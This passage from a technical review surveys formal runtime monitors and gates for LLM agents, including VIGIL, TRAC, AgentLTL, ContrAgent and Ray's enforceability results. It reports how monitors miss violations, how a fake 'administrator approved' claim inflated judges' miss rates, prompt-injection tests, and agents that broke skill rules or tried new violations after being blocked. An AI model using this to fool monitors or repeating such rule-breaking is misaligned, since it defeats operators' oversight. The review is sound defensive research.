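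*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) presents a monitor that turns such instructions into formal rules and uses an SMT solver to check the agent's whole trace against them. Three other systems from the same year, TRAC, AgentLTL and ContrAgent, check whole traces without a solver.

### An artifact that nobody validated

The running example in the VIGIL paper comes from a recorded run in which an agent processes video from a car's dashboard camera. The agent must produce a mask of moving objects so that the planning software can avoid them. Since the camera moves too, the agent first estimates the camera's motion and saves the estimate as M. It then uses M to align the previous frame with the current one, and whatever still differs must be moving.

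Four rules apply:

1. The agent samples the video at 6 frames per second.
2. It creates the mask only after it has compensated for the camera's motion.
3. It validates the output before handing it over.
4. If an intermediate result requires validation, the agent validates it before another skill uses it.

In simplified form, the trace is:

| Step | Call | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sample the video | 6 frames per second | frames |
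| 2 | estimate the camera's motion | frames | M |
| 3 | align the previous frame | M | aligned frame |
| 4 | create the mask | aligned frame | mask |
| 5 | validate | mask | success |
| 6 | hand over | mask | none |

Every call is legitimate by itself, and the run satisfies the first three rules. It breaks the fourth at step 3, because no earlier call validated M. Step 5 checks only the format of the mask. If M is wrong, the mask can pass that check and still label a pedestrian as background.

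### Typed events and a complete record

An agent can read a file through a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request. A rule about reading files should cover all of these, so VIGIL converts every call into an event with the same four parts: an action, a set of named arguments, a status (success or error) and an excerpt of the output. It finds the arguments by using a catalogue of common commands and parsing the scripts that come with a skill.

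VIGIL also treats the trace as complete, so any event missing from it counts as not having happened. Without this assumption, VIGIL could never establish that nobody validated M. The assumption is a form of Anderson's second requirement, and it fails when the trace records only the call to a script and not what the script does. VIGIL then raises a false alarm if the script validated M, and misses the deletion if the script deleted a file.

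### Six forms of rule

A VIGIL rule selects events by *patterns*, which are conditions on an event's action, arguments, status or output. It then relates the patterns in one of six ways:

| Form | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | no event matches A | the agent never contacts the network |
| Precedence | A happens only after B | the agent hands over a file only after validating it |
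| Response | B follows every A at some point | the agent reads back every file that it writes |
| Bounded response | B follows every A within the next ℓ events | the agent reads the file back within three events |
| Resolution | B accompanies or follows the last A | after the final edit, the agent runs the tests |
| Until | after A, no C happens until B does | after a failed test, no release until a test passes |

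Two patterns can share a variable. The fourth rule in the video example is a precedence rule: the agent may align a frame with x only after it has validated x. In the recorded run, x is M, but the rule covers any estimate. For requirements that fit none of the six forms, a rule can combine patterns with "always", "not", "and", "at some earlier point" and "at some later point".

Li and colleagues call all these rules safety properties, but response is a liveness property by the definition used here, because the agent can always read the file back later. VIGIL checks such open obligations when the run ends, which is too late to block anything.

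Agent-C checks whether a prefix can still be extended to a trace that complies with the rules, so it blocks a logout while a file is still open if the rules forbid closing the file afterwards. VIGIL lets the logout through because it checks each rule separately against the events so far and finds no violation.

### From written instructions to a solver query

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafts the rules from the skill's instructions, the permitted forms, and the actions and argument names that occur in the trace. It does not judge whether the agent broke a rule. An ordinary program checks each draft against those actions and argument names and reports the clauses it cannot match to anything in the run.

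Taking the vocabulary from the run keeps the rules concrete, but a rule drafted early in the run has no term for a tool the agent first uses later. A live monitor would have to redraft its rules as new tools appear or reuse rules from earlier runs. Li and colleagues suggest storing the rules for each skill, mainly to save time.

For each rule, VIGIL then unfolds the trace into one condition per event, as in the approval example. The condition for step 3 is:

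(step 3 aligns a frame with M) → (step 1 validates M) ∨ (step 2 validates M)

The solver, Z3, receives the facts of the trace and all the conditions for that rule. The facts make the left side true and both alternatives on the right false, so the query is unsatisfiable. The unsatisfiable core contains the condition for step 3, so the operator can see which call broke the rule. In a live run, VIGIL would block that call before it takes effect. The operator's system could then stop the agent, ask the user, or restore an earlier state and let the agent plan again.

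VIGIL requests a *minimal* core, from which nothing can be removed without losing the contradiction, so the core may omit some violations. If the agent also aligned a later frame with a second unvalidated estimate, N, either violation alone would contradict the rule, and the core would include only one. An auditor who wants the full list has to drop the reported condition and run the query again, or evaluate each condition separately. This matters less in live use, where VIGIL would already have blocked the first violation.

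### Results on recorded runs

For their main test, Li and colleagues collected 152 agent runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without. Some came from SkillsBench, a published set of runs. The researchers produced the others by recording Claude Sonnet 4.6 as it performed tasks from Skill-Inject, which includes no recorded runs. Those tasks involve malicious text hidden in skill files.

They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, Progent (which turns a policy into a list of permitted tool calls) and Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole trace. The F1 score in the last column combines recall (the share of violations caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

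| Monitor | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 | 76.8% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 57.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 50.3% |

The test favours VIGIL in two ways. Li and colleagues kept a run as a violation only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace, so the sample contains few violations that leave no evidence there. They also tested AgentSpec with rules that could not use earlier events, although its Python conditions can read the trace so far. The result is therefore stronger evidence for checking the whole trace than for preferring VIGIL to well-written AgentSpec rules.

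VIGIL's lead nearly disappears on two other test sets, where most violations are visible in a single call. AgentDojo tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. On 629 of its cases, VIGIL's F1 was 94.2% and the judge's was 94.1%. On 546 cases from SafeAgentBench, which tests household robots, VIGIL scored 96.3% and AgentSpec scored 96.0%.

Some of VIGIL's errors come from the drafting model. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the drafted rule left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. VIGIL also missed a violation because the trace showed only the call to a script, which created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between.

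Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each part contributed. Without the step that extracts arguments from commands, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9% and precision from 89.6% to 78.0%. Without the structured format for drafting rules, recall was 90.3% and precision 86.7%. They did not replace the solver with a simpler program that evaluates the same conditions.

VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per trace on average, including 4.05 seconds to draft the rules and 0.27 seconds for the solver's check. The drafting time hardly depends on the length of the trace, because a run soon stops introducing new tools and argument names. A live monitor has to repeat only the check at every call it guards.

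In another study, VIGIL monitored 216 runs with published skills and raised 44 alerts. The researchers confirmed 34 of these as violations, but did not report how many violations VIGIL missed. One Databricks skill requires the agent to stop if its command-line program is older than version 0.292.0, but the skills that deploy software don't include this requirement. One agent carried on after its check failed to confirm that the version was recent enough. Another agent saved a spreadsheet in a mode that destroys its formulas, despite a warning in the skill.

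The monitor's alerts also helped to find a rule missing from a skill's instructions. An NVIDIA skill set no limit on retries, so an agent kept submitting jobs to expensive processors after each failure. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

None of these tests involved blocking a live agent. The main results and those on AgentDojo and SafeAgentBench come from recorded or replayed runs. In the study of published skills, the researchers replaced external programs with stand-ins that only logged each command. VIGIL can block calls, but the evidence so far shows only how well it detects violations, not how agents behave after a block.

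### TRAC: labels from a model, order from a formula

VIGIL reads its facts from tool calls, whose arguments don't show whether an agent followed a company rule such as "greet the customer warmly before discussing anything else". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, May 2026) presents TRAC, a system that handles such rules in two steps. A language model or another labeler determines which basic statements are true at each point in the trace, and an LTL algorithm then checks their order.

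The algorithm is called *progression*. After each event, it rewrites the rule into the requirement that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For a formula φ, it uses the following steps, among others:

- a basic statement becomes *true* or *false*, depending on the current label;
- G φ becomes (φ after progression) ∧ G φ;
- F φ becomes (φ after progression) ∨ F φ.

The resulting formulas are the states of the rule's automaton, as in the LTLf construction, but progression computes them one at a time during the run. Alamdari and colleagues prefer this to building the automaton in advance because operators can add or remove rules at any time and because people and language models can read the remaining formula.

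Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labels are perfect, meaning that when it reports a violation, no continuation can satisfy the rule. But it may report the violation late. If a policy both forbids and requires a send after every read, the monitors of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart report a violation at the first read. Progression instead leaves G ¬send ∧ F send, which no trace can satisfy, but the rewriting steps alone do not reduce it to *false*. Alamdari and colleagues cite the view that such rules are rare in practice.

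The tests of TRAC used logs from agents in three simulated environments: a delivery company with trucks, a kitchen, and a science laboratory. A typical rule was that package 3 must arrive before package 2. TRAC had a higher F1 score over 40 runs than language models that judged the logs directly. Even with a small model as its labeler, TRAC scored higher than the largest model did as a judge. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help, so their difficulty seems to be reasoning about order.

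The correct answers in this test came from running TRAC with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labeling errors, while a judge also lost points wherever it interpreted a rule differently from TRAC. Labels were 77% to 79% accurate in the delivery environment and 98% to 99% in the laboratory.

In a separate test, Alamdari and colleagues generated traces of random events and asked models whether event A was eventually followed by event B. Smaller models became less accurate once about ten steps separated the two events, and their accuracy was close to chance at larger distances. The leading models did well on this rule but had similar trouble with a more complex one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

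TRAC can also intervene in a live run. It samples possible next steps, estimates the risk of a violation within three steps, and acts if the risk is too high. It can choose the safest of five alternative outputs, add the remaining formula to the prompt in plain English, or hand the step to a model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. In live tests in simulated environments, at least one of these methods reduced violations for every combination of model and environment, without a large loss in task performance. Like ProbGuard, this version relies on estimates, so it can't guarantee compliance.

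### AgentLTL: one set of rules for blocking and training

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026) uses temporal rules for scoring, blocking and training. Its language adds quantifiers to LTL, so a rule can apply to every file an agent has read. AgentLTL checks such a rule by listing the files in the trace and evaluating the rule for each one, without a solver or an automaton.

Each rule has a weight, and an agent's compliance score is the weight of the rules it obeyed divided by the total weight of all the rules. For example, if an agent obeys two rules with weights 4 and 3 but breaks one with weight 1, its score is 7/8. Rules about the order of calls have the highest weights, so that a single arithmetic mistake does not outweigh an otherwise correct procedure.

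To block calls, AgentLTL adds each proposed call to the trace and checks the rules that have bad prefixes. It checks rules such as "eventually close the file" only when the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of responding to a violation. *Block-and-warn* rejects the call and warns the agent, but executes the call if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. Block-and-warn is therefore not sound, although agents rarely repeated a rejected call this way. *Soft-block* rejects the repeated call too, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

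The tests used 12 kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, with simple arithmetic tools. Each model completed 360 runs per setting, and the average compliance scores were:

| Model | No blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
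| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking can lower the score because the score also counts calls that the agent should have made. If soft-block ends a run early, the agent never makes the remaining calls. Soft-block was the worst of the three settings for three of the seven models, whereas block-and-warn helped five.

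The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 300 examples. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference trace. On the full benchmark, the share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, the share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. Training makes violations rarer but does not rule them out, so a trained agent still needs a monitor if a rule must hold every time.

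Elkoussy and Perez also used a rule that every name, file path and number in an agent's answer must appear in some tool output. On questions about software, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly but broke this rule in 49.7% of cases, presumably because it relied on memory. An answer with no names, file paths or numbers satisfies the rule, so a refusal counts as compliant.

### ContrAgent: contracts between an agent and its environment

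In September, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presented ContrAgent. Each of its rules is a *contract* with two LTLf formulas, an assumption about what the agent's environment must provide and a guarantee about what the agent must do in return. For example, a contract can assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and require the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

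Another contract requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42:

(¬refund U approve) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

Before each call, ContrAgent checks whether the basic statements, such as "amount ≤ 42", are true. The temporal part of the monitor then works only with true-or-false values. If the agent proposes a refund of $50 after an approval, "amount ≤ 42" is false, the guarantee fails permanently, and ContrAgent blocks the call. Each formula has a finite automaton, but it could be huge, so ContrAgent avoids building it by using progression, as TRAC does.

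ContrAgent also helps agents meet obligations. If a contract requires a particular tool as the next action, ContrAgent reminds the agent and rejects every other call, so the agent can break the rule only by ending the session. If a contract requires the action at some later time, ContrAgent waits until the session ends, prompts the agent to perform any action still missing, and records a failure if the agent does not.

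Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks in seven domains, such as banking and libraries. Each task comes with a written procedure that either permits or forbids the customer's request. The agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted 40 tasks per domain. *Success* is the share of permitted requests the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden requests that did not go through.

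| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success still fell to 68% with ContrAgent because the model was less capable.

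ContrAgent did less well when recorded SOPBench runs were replayed. It caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs by a range of models, but only 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover, but it is unclear why the same gaps did not reduce safety in the live test.

The other tests also used recorded runs. Across 22 models on AgentDojo, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. These contracts took the legitimate recipients from each task's reference solution, which an operator would not have in real use. A second set, learned from the attacks, cut the share to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks.

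On tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, ContrAgent found violations in runs that had reached the correct result. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but for each of these tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. In nearly all of its successful runs, it broke a rule against sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn. When Xiao and colleagues left out this rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rose from zero to between 19% and 59%.

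### Solver or automaton

The four systems differ in what they do during a run and in how they use a language model:

| System | Method during the run | Language model's role in checking | What the operator learns | Live blocking or steering tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | one solver query per rule | drafts the rules | the call that broke the rule | no |
| TRAC | progression | can label every step | the steps that led to the verdict | yes, in simulated environments |
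| AgentLTL | direct evaluation of the trace | none | each broken rule | yes, with arithmetic tools |
| ContrAgent | progression | drafts contracts, which people review | the contract, the call and a suggested next step | yes, on SOPBench |

The rule about M needs a variable, because a run can produce any number of estimates and the monitor has to record which ones the agent validated. VIGIL can express such a rule directly. ContrAgent's formulas contain only true-or-false statements, so a programmer would have to write a statement that itself maintains a list of the validated estimates. But a rule with variables does not require a solver. AgentLTL can go through the estimates one by one, and MonPoly would keep them in a table.

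VIGIL gives its solver a complete trace in which every fact is known. A solver adds nothing to the verdict in this case, as Kallwies and colleagues observed about exact inputs. The solver also supplies an unsatisfiable core that identifies a call breaking the rule, but a program could find that call, and any others that break the rule, by evaluating the conditions one at a time. VIGIL's advantage in the tests more likely comes from its typed events and its use of the whole trace. This is consistent with the tests in which it could not extract arguments, where its recall fell sharply.

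ContrAgent is much faster, with a median of 0.1 milliseconds per call on SOPBench with 38 to 65 contracts, compared with 270 milliseconds for VIGIL's solver to check a whole trace. The two measurements used different rules and computers, but this hardly matters given the size of the gap. Either delay is tolerable for an agent that needs several seconds to choose each call. The difference grows in long runs because the time ContrAgent's progression takes per event does not depend on the length of the trace, while VIGIL's formula compares each event with many earlier ones.

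All four verdict procedures are deterministic once the rules and labels are fixed, so a language model's errors enter through the rules or the labels. A reviewer can correct a mistake in a ContrAgent contract before the agent starts. VIGIL drafts rules from a vocabulary that includes text from the run, some of which an attacker may have written. Li and colleagues report no test of attacks on this step. TRAC with a model as labeler can make a new mistake at every step, but it is the only one of the four designed for events that need interpretation, such as a warm greeting.

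A solver is more useful when part of the trace is still unknown. Agent-C uses one to search for an allowed continuation. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) uses one before the run begins. The agent first writes a plan with branches for different tool results, such as whether a customer booked a flight within the last 24 hours. Dafny, a program verifier, then checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules, including rules that require a later action. If the check fails, the agent revises the plan. Because the agent may depart from its plan during the run, a monitor also evaluates each proposed call on the trace so far, without using a solver.

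He and colleagues tested Soteria live on 207 tasks with four models. It followed the rules in every task, while no other method scored above 93% on any of the three test sets. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for AgentSpec, but cost more than twice as much per task. The researchers corrected faulty rules and added missing ones while they examined the results, so the perfect score applies to the final set of rules.

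They also measured how much each part of Soteria contributed on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unchecked plan led to 13 violations. Checking the plan reduced them to 10, and adding the run-time monitor eliminated them. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 44% with the unchecked plan to 60% with the full system.

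## 2026: which agent policies can be enforced, and how blocking changes the agent

Most of the agent monitors described so far can intervene just before a tool call takes effect, though their rule languages and algorithms differ. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies any monitor in that position can enforce, much as Schneider did for programs. The answer depends on whether the monitor has reliable facts or relies on a fallible classifier, and on how the agent reacts to being blocked.

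### A gate in front of irreversible actions

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- It sends nothing after the user has revoked its access.

A *gate* receives each proposed call and the history of calls that have already taken effect. It must immediately allow the call, block it or substitute another one. Allowed calls are final. If the gate blocks a call, the call has no effect and the agent continues. Ray requires the gate to be sound and also transparent in a strict sense, meaning that it must pass each call of an allowed trace as soon as the call arrives.

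Suppose the gate gets correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. Ray proves that it can then enforce a policy that allows at least one trace exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The policy is a safety property.
2. A *register automaton* can recognise which prefixes are still good. This is a finite automaton that can also store data, such as a name. Ray's version can keep a separate counter for each recipient as well.

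If both conditions hold, the gate runs the automaton and blocks any call that would complete a bad prefix. If the policy is not a safety property, an agent can propose a violating trace that has no bad prefix, so a transparent gate must allow every call in it.

Ligatti and colleagues found the same limit in 2003 for monitors that must output each allowed event before considering the next. Ray's theorem also describes exactly the memory needed for rules about data. Replacing an action instead of blocking it does not let the gate enforce more policies, but a suitable substitute may inconvenience the user less.

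### Paying before confirming

Ray uses the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" to compare gates with edit automata. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must decide before any confirmation can appear. If it blocks the payment, it alters the trace "pay, confirm", which the rule allows. If it allows the payment and the agent never confirms, the money is gone and the rule is broken. Replacing the payment with an equivalent one has the same result as allowing it, and replacing it with a different action would again alter an allowed trace.

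An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives. A designer who has only a gate can require the confirmation *before* the payment, which turns the rule into a safety property.

Some newer systems recover part of the ability to delay actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. Changes to local files go into a shadow copy, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole and either releases everything or discards it.

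In Cordon's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each call looks reasonable alone, but the message may reveal the key. In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any forbidden effect occurred, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) similarly delays effects that can wait and tries to compensate for reversible ones that have already happened.

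An outbox doesn't help when the agent needs the reply to a message before it can continue. Edit automata have the same problem with events that return a result. A monitor also has to know which actions it can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label their tools as read-only or destructive. These labels don't specify how to reverse an action, what reversal costs or how long it remains possible.

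### Spending caps and rules that never apply

The daily limit on transfers needs a counter for each combination of recipient and day. With a limit of $100, the gate works as follows:

| Proposed transfer | Total so far for that recipient and day | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, $60 to Ann | $0 | allow |
| Monday, $70 to Bob | $0 | allow |
| Monday, $50 to Ann | $60 | block, because the total would be $110 |
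| Monday, $40 to Ann | $60 | allow |
| Tuesday, $50 to Ann | $0 | allow |

The gate never has to reset a counter, because each day starts with a new counter. But it needs a trusted clock, since an agent that could choose the date could avoid the limit.

A policy that can never block a call is probably a mistake, so its author may want to check for this before deploying it. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this for every policy with two counters that it can increment, decrement and test for zero. The proof uses the same counter machines as Felli and colleagues' proof about arithmetic rules. For any such machine, Ray constructs a policy that is violated exactly when the machine halts. A gate can still enforce this policy by simulating the machine.

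The spending cap avoids this problem because its counters only increase and the rule compares them only with a constant. Two simplifications then make the check possible:

- Every total above $100 has the same consequences, so in whole dollars an algorithm needs to distinguish only the totals from 0 to 100 and "more than 100".
- Recipients do not affect one another, so if any run can exceed a limit, a run with a single recipient can.

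The problem is then in PSPACE, like the enforceability test for LTL. It could become undecidable again if a rule compared two counters, as in "Ann never receives more than Bob", because the difference between two increasing counters can go down as well as up.

### When a classifier supplies the facts

A program can look up whether a recipient is on the approved list, but it usually needs a classifier to judge whether an email contains personal data. Ray models this classifier, or *judge*, as giving each call a score, and the gate blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. The gate can let a violation through (a *miss*) or stop a harmless call (a *false block*). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

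The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows which rule produces the fewest false blocks for a given miss rate, among all rules that use the same scores. That rule blocks a call when its score is sufficiently more likely for a violation than for a harmless call. Improving on it requires a better judge or more information.

One of Ray's experiments shows how much a judge's information can matter. It used 123 pairs of identical tool calls, in which the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call cannot tell them apart. When the source was included, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters (7B) gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. The 3B version did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

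Even a low miss rate may be too high over a long run. If a judge misses 5% of violations and an agent attempts 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming independent errors.

### What a calibrated bound promises

Ray's certificate limits the probability that a run contains a violation to a chosen value δ. It uses conformal risk control, a method that sets a threshold from past examples without assuming any particular distribution of scores:

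1. Collect the judge's scores for n known violations.
2. Divide δ by H, the maximum number of calls in a run, to get the permitted miss rate per call.
3. Compute k = (n + 1) × δ/H, rounded down.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores. If k is 0, block every call.

If a new violation is *exchangeable* with the examples, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. The probability that it scores below the threshold is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ/H. Adding this bound over H calls gives a total of at most δ.

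The bound holds on average over possible calibration samples and future runs. It does not limit false blocks, so a gate can satisfy it trivially by blocking everything, and must do so when there are too few known violations to calibrate on. For a bound of 10% on runs of 20 calls, the permitted miss rate is 0.5% per call, and the gate needs at least 199 known violations before it can allow anything. Calibrating on whole runs removes the division by the run length H, but then the recorded runs must be exchangeable with future ones.

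*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the same method separately to each role that an argument can play in a tool call, so a designer can accept less risk for some arguments than for others. Each role needs enough examples of its own, so the method pools roles that have too few.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 harmless requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything, because each calibration sample contained too few violations. With a target of 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that it met the target.

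These judges saw only short instructions, without the tool calls or their history. On a smaller set of 60 labeled actions, where violations were easier to recognise, the 7B Qwen judge missed 6.4% of them and blocked only 3% of harmless actions at the 10% target.

An attacker can also undermine the calibration. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already given approval to the text the judge reads, without changing the underlying request. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 22.9% to 80%. Two Claude 4.5 models missed slightly fewer violations, though the change was within the margin of error.

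If an attack can raise the miss rate by at most η per call, the bound for a run rises from δ to δ + Hη. With 20 calls, an increase of two percentage points per call adds 40 points to the bound. The attack doesn't affect the spending cap, because the gate computes totals without using the judge.

### A blocked agent tries something else

The lemma and the certificate treat the proposed calls as given, but an agent may respond to a block by proposing a different violation. Ray uses two hypothetical agents to show why logs from unmonitored runs cannot reveal this. Both start by proposing a call that violates the policy. If a gate allows the call, neither agent proposes another violation. If the gate blocks it, one agent proposes no more violations, but the other may try a new one. Their logs look the same when nothing is blocked, even though a gate has to block more calls from the second agent.

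A small model shows how a gate can take this into account. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score and the rest a low score. Violations make up 80% of the high-scoring proposals and 20% of the low-scoring ones. After a block, the agent makes one more attempt, which always gets the same low score. This attempt is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal had a high score, and 2% of the time if it had a low one.

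A gate that blocks only high scores lets a violation through in 36% of runs. In 12% of runs the violation is a first proposal with a low score, and in 24% it is a second attempt. To reduce the total to 5%, a gate that uses only the current score and the step must block an average of 0.863 harmless proposals per run. A gate that also uses the earlier score must block only 0.551, because it can treat the two kinds of second attempt differently.

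Ray then ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent on 949 AgentDojo cases without a gate and with gates based on two different judges:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks, of 949 | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The 3B judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

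Ray also reran the 389 cases from the other three areas and compared the outcomes case by case. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so that gate was followed by almost as many new successful attacks as it prevented. Ray takes the new successes as direct evidence that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour. But some may be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks on these cases without a gate also changed between the two experiments, from 45 to 38.

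### Blocks that help the agent finish

Blocking can also make agents more successful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks of tau2-bench, whose tools carry out any well-formed call even if the airline's policy forbids it. For example, an agent that cancels a non-refundable booking gets no error message, and the customer's record is then wrong. Such silent errors made up 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

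The researchers wrote four gates, which are short programs that read the database before a change and use no language model. They later checked each block against the reference solution for the task, and counted it as correct if that solution also avoided the call:

| The gate blocks | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| cancelling a booking that does not qualify | 161 | 161 |
| changing a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 70 |
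| changing baggage at the wrong price or removing bags | 42 | 2 |
| changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

With these gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the test with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated.

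As with Agent-C's gains in utility, the improvement came from runs in which the agent was blocked and then found a permitted way to finish. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on tasks where a gate intervened, while the small change on other tasks could be chance. Most of the gain came from the cancellation gate. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without it did so at most once in 16. In another task, the agent kept hitting the same block and failed every time.

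The gates did not help in the online shop, whose tools already reject many forbidden calls. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, mostly because a faulty gate blocked corrected calls. The gates are also not strictly sound, since a call goes through if the gate's own code crashes.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to generate similar gates from a written policy. Many of the raw rules were unusable. One required authentication before any action, which also blocked the tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never begin. An automatic check repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules for such structural defects. With the remaining rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made fewer state-changing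 calls, 116 instead of 353.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

Reddy and colleagues' gates give a reason for each block, so part of the improvement may come from the explanation. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, separated the two effects. They wrote their rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the program that evaluates the rules follows their formal definition. Five Qwen models then attempted tau2-bench tasks under three conditions:

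| | No monitor | Block only | Block with the broken rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions that the agent later carried out correctly | none | 34 | 48 |

Agents that received no explanation often repeated the same call. The hint reduced the repetition, but agents still recovered from only 9.1% of blocked actions. With the hint, recoveries rose from 3 to 10 for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, but stayed at 5 for the smallest, which has 0.8 billion.

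Monitoring did not raise average success here, perhaps because there was little to correct. Sankar and colleagues found that a forbidden call had changed data in only 28 of 1,390 unmonitored runs. In the earlier airline test, by contrast, the gates intervened in a third of GPT-4o-mini's runs.

A record of a failed call may make an agent more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the transcript included a failed call and its error message, the probability of choosing that call again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from the call's exact text, and telling the models not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the text with a description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect.

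Deleting the failed attempt entirely made the model more likely to repeat it exactly, because the prompt was the same as before. Agent-C also deletes rejected calls when it backtracks, but it penalises repeating them. It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models.

A monitor could also correct a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes that would make the recorded blocked calls permissible, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. For 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong argument, the search found a correction and proved that the policy allows it, typically in two milliseconds. No agent has received such a correction during a run, so the effect on the agent's later behaviour is unknown.

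### Text that has not yet reached the user

Sankar and colleagues also tested attacks that do harm through the agent's reply, which a gate on tool calls does not check. These attacks succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel runs with a monitor and 41.0% without one.

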